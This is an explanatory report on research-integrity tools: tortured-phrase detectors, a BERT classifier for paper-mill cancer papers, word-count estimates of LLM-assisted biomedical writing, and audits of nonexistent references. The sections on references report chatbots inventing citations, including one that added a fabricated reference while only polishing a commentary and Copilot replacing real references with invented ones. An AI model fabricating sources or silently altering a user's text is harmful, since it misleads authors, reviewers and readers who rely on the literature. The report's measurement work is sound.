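Other detectors are meant to fix particular weaknesses of the screener. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wanted a tool that publishers could run without subscribing to Dimensions. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, they turned the fingerprints into regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches directly against text, and ran them on papers that Hindawi published from 2020 to 2022.

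The new detector flagged 2,455 papers, 1,948 of which the screener had also flagged. Together they found 3,371 papers and agreed on 58% of them, which is low for two programs using the same list. The researchers checked 200 results by hand. In 100, both programs had found listed phrases in the paper. Another 48 were false alarms, caused by faulty queries or by the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures. The other 52 were misses, partly because the new detector skips figures, tables and references. The 200 were the top results, not a random sample, and the check covered only whether the phrases were in the papers, not whether the papers were plagiarised. Still, about a quarter were false alarms, which is a lot, so anyone who uses a flag against an author should first open the paper and find the phrases.

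Martel and colleagues tried to find tortured phrases that were not on any existing list, using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Their program hides one word of a sentence and has the model predict it from the words around it. After "random" in a passage about machine learning, the model would give "forest" a high probability and "timberland" a very low one. If one word in a noun phrase is too improbable, the program marks the whole phrase.

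The best version caught 87% of the tortured phrases in the test, and 61% of the phrases it marked were tortured. It missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly marked "brain tumor". The test sentences came from text the researchers knew to be spun, where tortured phrases are common. Such phrases are extremely rare in ordinary papers, so most of what the program marked there would be false positives. The program is useful for suggesting new phrases to specialists, as Martel and colleagues propose, but much less useful as evidence against a paper.

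In December 2025, Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, went further and tried to recover the original wording. Their program also uses SciBERT, and scores a phrase of N words or word fragments by the average of the logarithms of their probabilities:

S = (1/N) · Σ log P(word | the words around it)

Genuine technical terms mostly scored around −4.5, or a typical probability of about 1 in 90 per word if the logarithms are natural. The program treats anything under −8, or about 1 in 3,000, as suspicious. "Malignant growth cell lines" scored −11.2. The program then looks for the paper the passage was copied from, finds the matching sentence and takes the original term ("cancer", in this case) from there.

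The program restored the right term in 23.67% of 300 test pairs. SciBERT without access to the sources restored none, because it treats "huge data" as no less plausible than "big data". The 300 pairs were easier than real cases, because the researchers had made 60% of them and supplied the correct source document with every pair. When they compared 50 spun manuscripts with their sources, similarity scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. The program rejects any match under 0.45, so it would reject many correct ones. Finding a source is still useful, since an editor can compare the two texts side by side and see the copying without a score.

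### Social science and policy vocabulary

Research on AI governance borrows its terms from law, politics and economics, where the screener has had few phrases to search for. In early 2025 its list had 6,545 fingerprints, and only 42 of them came from the humanities and social sciences. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues added more by looking at abbreviations, which spinners often leave alone while changing the words next to them, as in "World Exchange Association (WTO)". They took 135 abbreviations from two social science thesauri, put the full names through Spinbot, and got 121 new fingerprints.

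They matched 650 documents in Dimensions using the new and old fingerprints. After removing irrelevant and inaccessible ones and reading the rest, they judged 26 problematic. They found one more in a Hindawi education journal. Then they searched a German repository of 87,233 social science documents for any abbreviation that did not fit its full name, which produced 9,322 suspect documents. They had checked 5,048 of these by the time they published, and five were problematic.

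Nearly all the rest had innocent explanations. CNRS, for instance, is the French abbreviation for what English writers call the National Centre for Scientific Research. Vocabulary in these fields is also less fixed. The researchers first took "internal war" for a spun version of "civil war", then learned that both are genuine terms.

The search found only 32 problematic documents, but it was too limited to show that policy research has largely escaped machine paraphrasing. In Dimensions, it used only 163 fingerprints and could not open papers behind paywalls. Each of the 26 documents from Dimensions contained between one and six fingerprints, so most would probably fall below the screener's usual threshold. A paraphrasing tool can turn "electoral integrity" into "uprightness of the votes", which is on the fingerprint list, but much policy writing has no technical terms to distort, so a paraphrased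 paragraph about accountability may just read like bad prose.

### A classifier that flagged 261,245 cancer papers

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), a much larger screening study published in The BMJ by researchers at Queensland University of Technology in Australia and colleagues, used a language model instead of a list of phrases. The model, BERT, is an older one from Google that can learn to sort texts into categories. The researchers trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper mill papers to distinguish them from genuine cancer research, then ran it on cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 papers, or 9.87%, according to *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026), which reproduces the study's main figures.

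This is far more than the screener's 1 in 4,900, but the two tools detect different things. The screener flags only papers that contain a mangled phrase, while the classifier flags papers that resemble known paper mill products, even if they are in perfect English. QUT (2026) stressed that the flagged papers are not confirmed frauds and that specialists need to check them.

The number of flagged papers that came from mills depends on how often the classifier flags genuine ones. Its 91% accuracy in testing does not give this rate, because accuracy combines false alarms with misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of genuine papers, it would produce about 238,000 false alarms in 2.6 million papers, nearly as many as the total it flagged.

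The figures over time suggest that it does much better. Lacsina reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that the flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% by 2022. The first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s. If there were few or no mills in the early 2000s, most of that 1% must be false alarms, and at the same rate today, false alarms would make up only about 26,000 of the 261,245 flagged papers. This assumes that genuine papers have not come to sound more like mill papers. They may have, because laboratories in some areas of cancer biology now publish many studies with the same design.

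The classifier flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones. Survey evidence of paper buying in Chinese hospitals makes a large gap believable. But if many of the retracted papers in the training set had Chinese authors, the classifier may also have learned a style of English that honest Chinese researchers use. An author who thinks the screener made a mistake can look up the phrases and explain them, but can say little to contest the classifier's resemblance score.

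General features of style work far worse than either. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, compared 800 papers retracted for fraud, such as fabricated data, with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. A model using more than 100 measures of word choice classified 71.6% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and the best model reached 75.6%. The first model caught 75% of the fraudulent papers but also flagged 32% of the genuine ones. In a set of 10,000 papers of which 100 were fraudulent, it would flag about 75 of those and nearly 3,200 genuine papers. Fabricating data changes the prose only slightly, and Markowitz found that the fraudulent papers were slightly easier to read than the genuine ones.

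### False alarms and wrong explanations

Papers about tortured phrases contain many of them, so Besançon expects the screener to flag his own paper on the subject and relies on a human reader to clear it. A fixed rule would struggle with such cases because the wording is identical and only the purpose differs. Cabanac noted in 2021 that some phrases are nonsense in one field and normal in another, and he proposed measuring how likely a phrase is within its own field. The screener's table still lists 61 flagged chapters in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Disability*, none of them retracted, and a quirk of vocabulary seems at least as likely an explanation as plagiarism.

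Publishers can also correctly identify tortured phrases but misjudge their cause. The clearest example is the Sage retraction notice that linked such phrases to an LLM and was later corrected. The retracted paper, on detecting plaques in coronary arteries, came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. It used "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance" and "dreariness and mortality" for "morbidity and mortality". Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, published in February 2026, dates the retraction to October 2025 and the correction to January 2026. AcademicJobs gives dates two years earlier, but Retraction Watch is the better source because it was in touch with Cabanac.

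The mistake matters because a publisher that believes chatbots write like this will search for tortured phrases to find chatbot text, and will clear the chatbot text that has none.

Authors often defend their phrases by pointing out that these already exist in the literature, Cabanac told Retraction Watch. They do exist there, because of the spinners. He thinks that LLMs may one day pick the phrases up from published papers and start producing them, in which case a fingerprint would no longer identify the tool. To his knowledge, this has not happened yet.

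### Fluent paraphrase

A plagiarist can ask a chatbot to reword a copied paper, and the result will keep the established technical terms. The screener will find nothing in it, and a plagiarism checker will find few matching strings. Researchers anticipated this problem. Wahle and colleagues published *How Large Language Models Are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* in 2022, and about a year later Martel and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs might paraphrase better than spinners. Maiti and colleagues now call fixed lists "brittle" against the rewording that advanced models produce.

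Detectors of machine-written text are not a dependable replacement. Maiti and colleagues cite experiments by Krishna and others in which a paraphrasing program made one family of detectors little better than guessing. The same experiments found that retrieval was a defence. Retrieval here means comparing a suspect text with a stored collection by meaning instead of wording. An editor could catch a copied paper this way only if the collection included the original, which is feasible in principle for published research. Retrieval can't catch a paper that a model wrote from scratch, because there is no original to find.

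Some authors and paper mills evidently kept using spinners long after chatbots, a better tool, became available for free. Of the 11,945 papers that the screener had flagged by October 2023, 1,278 were published that year. One 2024 IEEE conference on computing and networking has 657 flagged papers, the most of any conference in the table.

They will presumably switch eventually, and the number of newly published papers with tortured phrases will then fall. The screener's figures would look the same whether publishers' checks had discouraged copying or the copying had continued with better software.

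## Chatbot text in biomedical papers: estimating it from word counts

Chatbots rarely produce tortured phrases, but careless authors sometimes paste in part of the chatbot's reply along with the text they wanted. One paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal, included "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*. Few authors do this. Gray (2025) points out in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that the early cases numbered a few dozen, while journals publish several million papers a year.

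The other approach is to count ordinary words. Words such as "crucial" and "enhance" have become much more common in papers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers use the increase to estimate how many papers contain LLM-assisted text, though they can't tell which ones. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 do.

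### Leftover sentences on Google Scholar

Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", two stock responses that ChatGPT gave at the time. They read the 227 papers they found. In 88, the authors had declared using the chatbot or had a legitimate reason for the phrase. The other 139 contained undeclared chatbot text.

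Of the 139 papers, 89 appeared in journals outside the main indexes and 19 in indexed journals. The rest were student papers or working papers. Google Scholar lists all of these together and has no filter for peer review. More than half of the papers dealt with computing (32), the environment (27) or health (20), subjects on which officials look for evidence. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses, so if a journal retracted one, other copies would stay online without a warning.

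"GPT-fabricated" is a stronger label than the evidence supports. The researchers judged from reading the papers that nearly all probably had chatbot text throughout, but they did not investigate whether the authors had done the studies described. They also warned of the risk of "evidence hacking", the coordinated manipulation of society's evidence base, but did not report a case of it.

The count of 139 is almost useless for estimating how common chatbot text was in 2024, because an author only had to delete one sentence to escape the search.

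### The words that chatbots prefer

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that epidemiologists use for pandemics. Epidemiologists estimate how many people would have died in a normal year and count the deaths above that number. Kobak and his colleagues did the same with words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each word, they extended the 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the projected share of abstracts containing the word with the actual share.

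In 2024, 454 words appeared much more often than their past trends predicted. The previous record was 190 in 2021, when nearly all the words were about COVID, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Most of the 2024 words were verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, and the researchers classed 379 of the 454 as matters of style. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. A disease or new research topic would not explain such a change across every field, so they attributed it to LLMs.

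The same change also appears outside abstracts and outside biomedicine. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. From 2021 to 2025, the share containing "enhance" rose from 28% to 65%, and the share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%.

Holzwarth and colleagues searched for the 379 words in full papers from PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. They kept English papers from 2017 to 2025 that had introduction, methods, results and discussion sections, which left 1,194,287. For each word, they calculated the share of each month's papers that used it at least once. They then fitted a straight line to the monthly shares from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to the end of 2025 to estimate how common the word would have been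 if nobody had used LLMs.

### From a word count to a share of papers

Four quantities are involved, all of them shares between 0 and 1:

- q is the share of papers that contain the word.
- p_human is the share that would contain it if people had written everything without LLMs.
- p_LLM is the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it.
- β is the share of papers that are LLM-assisted, which is what the researchers want to know.

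The papers are a mixture of the two groups, so the observed share is a weighted average:

q = (1 − β) · p_human + β · p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides gives q − p_human = β · (p_LLM − p_human), and therefore:

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

The researchers can count q and read p_human off the trend line. They cannot observe p_LLM, because nobody knows which published papers are LLM-assisted. But it can't be more than 1, since at most all of those papers contain the word. Putting 1 in its place makes the bottom of the fraction as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

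β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 percentage points more than the 33% predicted by the trend line. LLMs must therefore have been used on at least 17% of abstracts. This estimate is too low, because a third of the LLM-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, without adding to the excess. Correcting for that gives at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. That figure assumes that every LLM-assisted abstract contains "these". If only 80% did, the true share would be 0.17 / 0.47, or 36%.

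The researchers get closer to the true share, β, by counting papers that contain any word from a long list. An LLM-assisted paper may lack "these" but is unlikely to lack every word on the list, so p_LLM approaches 1 and the bound approaches β. But if the list is so long that nearly every human-written paper also contains one of its words, 1 − p_human is close to zero, and a small error in the trend line produces a large error in the result.

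Rare words alone don't work well either. The 200 rarest marker words gave a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, presumably because many LLM-assisted abstracts contain none of them. So Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 lists, each containing all the marker words below a certain frequency. They discarded any list whose standard error was above 2.5 percentage points and, of the rest, kept the one with the highest bound. Nearly every paper usually contained at least one word from that list. When that happens, p_LLM must also be close to 1, so they treat the bound as an estimate of β rather than just a minimum.

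To test this, they simulated 100,000 texts and 500 marker words. On average, a marker word appeared in about 4% of the human texts, and each was 1.5 to 6 times as common in the LLM texts. They varied the share of LLM texts from none to all. The procedure always estimated that share to within 2 percentage points, while the simple excess greatly underestimated it.

The simulation tests the arithmetic well but not the trend line, because the researchers used the simulated human frequencies directly instead of extrapolating them. Every simulated LLM text also used the marker words at the full LLM rate, whereas a real author may have asked a chatbot to fix one paragraph, which would make the real estimates too low.

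### Most papers, but fewer than half of passages

| Part of the paper | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, passages of 255 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Whole paper | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The estimate for whole papers was 19% in 2023. The standard errors are mostly 2 or 3 percentage points. They account for scatter around the trend line, but not for the possibility that the trend is not straight.

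Authors have more chances to use a chatbot in a long section, and a longer passage of chatbot text is more likely to contain the words that chatbots overuse. To compare sections fairly, the researchers repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. By this measure, LLM assistance was twice as common in the Discussion as in the Methods. One would expect the most help in the Discussion, because authors have to argue there, while in the Methods they mostly list what they did, often in standard wording.

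Signs of LLM use appear in 89% of papers but in only about 40% of passages taken at random from anywhere in the papers (the last figure in the table). Many authors evidently used an LLM for only some parts of their papers.

The estimates also vary greatly by the country of the first author's institution. For 2025 as a whole, they were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the UK. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. The UK estimate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so it is less certain than South Korea's.

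In 2022, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries contained at least one of 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Authors elsewhere, who used to write with a smaller English vocabulary, now use these words about as widely as authors in English-speaking countries.

The gap in actual use may be smaller than the estimates suggest. Kobak and colleagues raised the possibility that native speakers use LLMs as often as non-native speakers but are better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. Holzwarth and colleagues used a single list of words for every country, which probably makes some national figures too low.

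### Why earlier estimates were lower

Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were LLM-assisted. The new estimate is 31%, and most of the difference comes from the formula. The earlier study used the simple excess, q − p_human, which equals β · (p_LLM − p_human). This equals β only if every LLM-assisted abstract contains the word and no other abstract does, which isn't true of any word. People hardly ever wrote "delves", but most LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain it. "These" is more common in LLM-assisted abstracts, but about a third of abstracts would contain it without LLMs.

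Gray also measured an excess, but in the full text of articles from all fields in Dimensions. He counted papers containing at least two of eight words, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". To set a deliberately high baseline, he assumed that the fastest annual growth from 2017 to 2022, 11.5%, would have continued for two more years. That predicted about 849,000 such papers in 2024, but there were 1,580,000. As a control, he did the same with papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow" and found almost no excess. The result is therefore reliable as a cautious minimum, but it misses any LLM-assisted paper that doesn't have two of the eight words.

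The top of the usual range for 2024, about 16%, comes from Kousha and Thelwall's *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026). It is the excess for only "underscore" and its variants.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, addressed the unknown p_LLM directly. They had an LLM produce scientific text, measured its word frequencies and calculated which mixture of human and LLM text best matched the published papers. In tests on mixtures of known composition, the error was under 3.5 percentage points. The weakness is that scientists may use different models and instructions than those used in the study. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this type estimated 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts in early 2024. The figures from Liang and colleagues also refer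 to sentences that an LLM changed substantially, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. If an LLM had rewritten one sentence in five of every abstract, their figure would be 20%, while Holzwarth's method would ideally give 100%.

Siler, in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), scored 7.3 million articles from four large publishers on how often they used 228 marker words, and compared the spread of scores before and after ChatGPT's release. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this method underestimates LLM use because it assumes that the scores of human and LLM-assisted papers do not overlap, and they do.

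| Study | Papers covered | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | Abstracts, as a minimum | 13.5% in 2024 |
| Gray | Articles in all fields, full text | Papers, on a cautious baseline | 12% in 2024 |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science preprints; Nature journals | Sentences in abstracts that an LLM substantially changed | 22.5% and 8.9% in September 2024 |
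| Siler | Articles from four publishers, full text | Papers | 12% in 2023, 36% in 2024, 57% in 2025 |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers in PMC, full text | Papers with signs of LLM use in any part | 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 |

Differences in method can affect these estimates more than several years of real change. In early 2024, Gray estimated that LLMs had played a part in 1.2% to 1.6% of 2023 papers, while Siler's figure for the same year is 12%. Comparing Gray's old figure with Holzwarth's new one would suggest a rise from about 1% to 77% in two years. Within Holzwarth's series, the rise is from 19% to 77%, which is still very fast.

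### Objections to the 89%

Kobak told China Science Daily that he first thought the team had made a mistake (Wang Fang, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, "90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"). Repeated checks persuaded him that the result was right. The word frequencies are not in dispute, but it is fair to ask what else could have raised them.

Researchers who read hundreds of LLM-assisted papers may pick up LLM vocabulary and start to write "crucial" without using an LLM, and there is some evidence that LLMs have already influenced how people speak. Holzwarth and colleagues reply that this effect is probably smaller and slower than the effect of direct LLM use. The country figures support this view, since the share of Chinese papers with at least one of the 251 words rose from 75% to 97% in three years, which is very fast for a habit picked up from reading.

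Some authors are avoiding words known to be signs of chatbot text. According to Gray, words such as "delve" stopped spreading or declined after several studies drew attention to them in spring 2024, while less well-known markers kept rising. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 terms became less common in 2025, with "delve" falling from 4.9% of articles to 2.1%. Newer models may also use the word less. Either effect lowers the estimates, and nobody knows which is larger.

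The trend line also becomes less reliable the further it extends past 2022, as Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge. Astronomers face the same problem. A September 2026 paper on LLM use in astronomy, quoted by telescoper (2026) in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, notes that the frequency without LLMs "stopped being observable in November 2022", so every estimate depends on a model of it. More data won't help, because nobody can observe what would have happened without chatbots.

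The published figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. In 2025, 95% of papers contained at least one of the 251 listed words, and the estimate of LLM use was 68%, which implies that the trend line predicted about 84% for human-written papers. If borrowed vocabulary had raised the human figure to 90%, the estimate would fall to 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%, so a six-point error in the trend line would lower the estimate by 18 points. The 89% comes from a different list and a single month, so the same calculation isn't possible, but that estimate is probably about as sensitive. An error of this size might change the exact figure, but LLM use would still be widespread and have grown fast.

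Holzwarth and colleagues cite surveys to support their estimates. In mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for help with writing. Older surveys fit less well. In spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used AI to edit a paper, while the estimate for that year's papers is 52%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since respondents may not admit to using a chatbot, and a paper with six authors can contain chatbot text if only one of them used it. But a survey of researchers can't confirm what percentage of papers contain chatbot text.

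### Why 89% assisted does not mean 89% contaminated

A paper counts towards the 89% whether an LLM wrote all of it or only corrected the grammar of its Discussion. Word counts can't separate the two, because chatbots add the same characteristic words in both cases. Gray thinks that many and probably most uses are innocuous polishing or translation. In the spring 2024 survey, 28% of researchers had used AI to edit a paper and only 8% to write a first draft, though the balance may have shifted in the two and a half years since.

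Translation or polishing by an LLM is not contamination if the authors did the work and checked the text, and it helps many of them. Thelwall and Kousha call it a welcome development, because having to publish in English has long held back researchers who are not fluent in it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) also found that LLMs lower the barriers for non-native speakers. An editor who treated marker words as grounds for suspicion would do the most harm to the authors who benefit most from legitimate help.

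The 89% figure is not an upper limit on contamination, because the word count would miss invented data in a paper that a person wrote without help, as well as most copies made with text-spinning software.

There are still reasons to worry about some of the 89%. Gray cites evidence that papers with marker words are retracted at perhaps almost twice the rate of others. But retractions are so rare (about 0.12% of 2021 papers) that even at double the rate, more than 99% of marked papers would not be retracted, so a marker word is very weak evidence against any one paper. Kobak told China Science Daily that he is concerned about Results sections because LLMs can invent data, though this is a risk and not a finding about these papers. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper does not mind competent scientists using LLMs to work faster, but he says much of the increase in submissions to the journal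 he edits comes from people who use them to produce plausible, flawed papers quickly.

Polished English used to be a rough sign of a careful author, but Kusumegi and colleagues find that it no longer is. Many journals ask authors what they used an LLM for, but few authors answer. Gray found a disclosure in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in Web of Science, or 0.06%. The rate is higher for biology preprints, 17% of which acknowledge an LLM, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Most disclosures collected in earlier research were for proofreading and editing, and only about 3.5% were for generating text. Authors who have a chatbot write their text are presumably the least likely to disclose it.

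A reader can catch some unchecked papers, without knowing how they were written, by looking up their references and finding that the cited works do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that research fields with more estimated LLM use also have more of these nonexistent references (a correlation of 0.44).

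## References to papers that do not exist

Marker words only suggest that an author may have used a chatbot. References are better evidence of careless work because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. A reference gives the work's authors, title, journal and year, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the work online. Careful authors sometimes get a page number wrong, but an author who cites a nonexistent paper can't have read it.

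A reference to a nonexistent paper shows that the authors never opened that source and that nobody at the journal caught the problem. It does not prove that an LLM was involved, since paper mills also make up references and paraphrasing tools garble real ones.

### How a chatbot makes up a reference

A chatbot that answers from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by choosing likely continuations. If thousands of papers cite a famous article in nearly the same words, the likely continuation is the correct one. For an obscure article, the chatbot may instead combine a surname common in the field, a title built from the field's usual terms, and a journal that publishes such work. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* reports that even specialists find these invented references hard to spot by eye.

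Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each, asked the models to supply the missing reference, and searched four indexes for every title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were to nonexistent papers.

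Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it got the authors right only 51.7% of the time, though it nearly always got the journal and year right. When it got the authors wrong, it typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself to a nonexistent paper, so there may be no real paper that fits. The models also had no web search, and retrieval seems to help a great deal. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a comparison of AI advice on a childhood operation, all 47 references from OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, were real, while DeepSeek made up 13 of 39.

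Rates from different tests are hard to compare. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to nonexistent works, according to *AI-assisted peer review*. The 2026 models had rates above 18% in the newer test, but this is far more likely because the task was harder than because the models got worse.

An author can also end up with a hallucinated reference without asking for one. Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, told Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and it had added a nonexistent reference. He missed it when he checked the list, and a journal editor then queried it.

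In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; Li Xiangyu and Mei Bao, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so references it produced are not in any public database. The authors had presumably picked real papers, and the tool replaced them with invented ones.

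### Searching for 111 million references

Tests of chatbots can't show how many of these references authors leave in their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues estimated this from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, dating from 2020 to August 2025. They narrowed the references down in four steps:

1. They extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in two large catalogues of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
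2. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove websites, news stories and other non-academic items from the rest, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up what remained in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited it.

The references that failed all four steps were still a mixture. Some were real works in journals that the catalogues don't cover, and others had titles that the software had garbled. Such failures also occurred before chatbots, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as the error rate of their own method and counted only the increase:

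hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

They did this with a regression, but the principle is the same as for excess words. The baseline is more reliable here because it was roughly flat, whereas many marker words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The method estimates how many references are hallucinated without identifying which ones.

| Collection | What it holds | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
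|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| PubMed Central (PMC) | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Judging from the August figures, nearly two thirds of them were in PMC, so most were in journal articles rather than preprints. SSRN has by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52. This matters for AI policy because many papers on AI law and the economics of AI appear there first.

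The estimate is probably low, as Zhao and colleagues say, because they checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. A hallucinated work that several papers have copied from one another could also pass the fourth step. The subtraction could also make the estimate too high, because it attributes every change since 2022 to LLMs. If authors now cite more blog posts and technical reports, any that GPT-4o-mini failed to remove would count as hallucinated. This probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because the increase was larger in papers with more signs of LLM use.

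The steepest rise began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take to get through a journal, but preprints, which skip that process, showed a rise at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained search functions and authors began using them as research assistants to find sources, as well as to improve their prose.

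### Why most affected papers have only a few

Hallucinated references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. Over the study period, the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other collections show the same pattern, although SSRN also had a 2-point rise in papers with mostly unmatched references.

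Zhao and colleagues think that authors ask a chatbot for sources, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and add some without checking. An author who finds that most of the list is correct may well trust the rest. Single authors and small teams had more hallucinated references than large teams, probably because fewer people read the list. Papers with hallucinated references also had less experienced last authors, who are usually the senior researchers. These last authors had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv by 2022 than the last authors of similar papers.

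A paper with two bad references out of 50 looks normal, and few people check every reference. arXiv moderators screen submissions but do not check reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had a much higher hallucination rate, 2.2% in August 2025, so careless references tend to go with other faults that moderators notice. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation.

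Peer review removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published version. The true figure could be a little lower, because some of these may be real works missing from the catalogues, which authors had no reason to delete. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth markedly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend among the rest.

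### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, looked for individual nonexistent references instead of estimating an excess. They examined 2,471,758 open-access papers that PMC received from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed number, and the researchers compared each of these with the record its number led to. They used software and an LLM to filter out harmless mismatches such as shortened titles, then searched for the remaining works in four indexes.

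They found 4,046 nonexistent references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and judged the system right 91% of the time, so a few hundred of the 4,046 are probably mistakes. The check did not measure how many nonexistent references the system missed.

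The Lancet audit probably missed most references to invented papers. The audited papers had about 39 checked references each, so the rate it found in late 2025 was about 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao's 0.27% for PMC in August. The main reason is likely that invented papers have no PubMed number, so the audit could catch one only if the reference carried another paper's number. The Lancet figures are therefore a minimum, but both studies found a rapid rise from mid-2024.

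Most of the affected papers (91%) had one or two nonexistent references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The worst case Topaz described to Lin was a paper on a specialised type of surgery, in which 18 of 30 checked references were to nonexistent works. Review articles had 57% more nonexistent references than other papers. Their longer reference lists may partly explain this, but the problem matters more in reviews because other researchers rely on them to find evidence. Some of the nonexistent works have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

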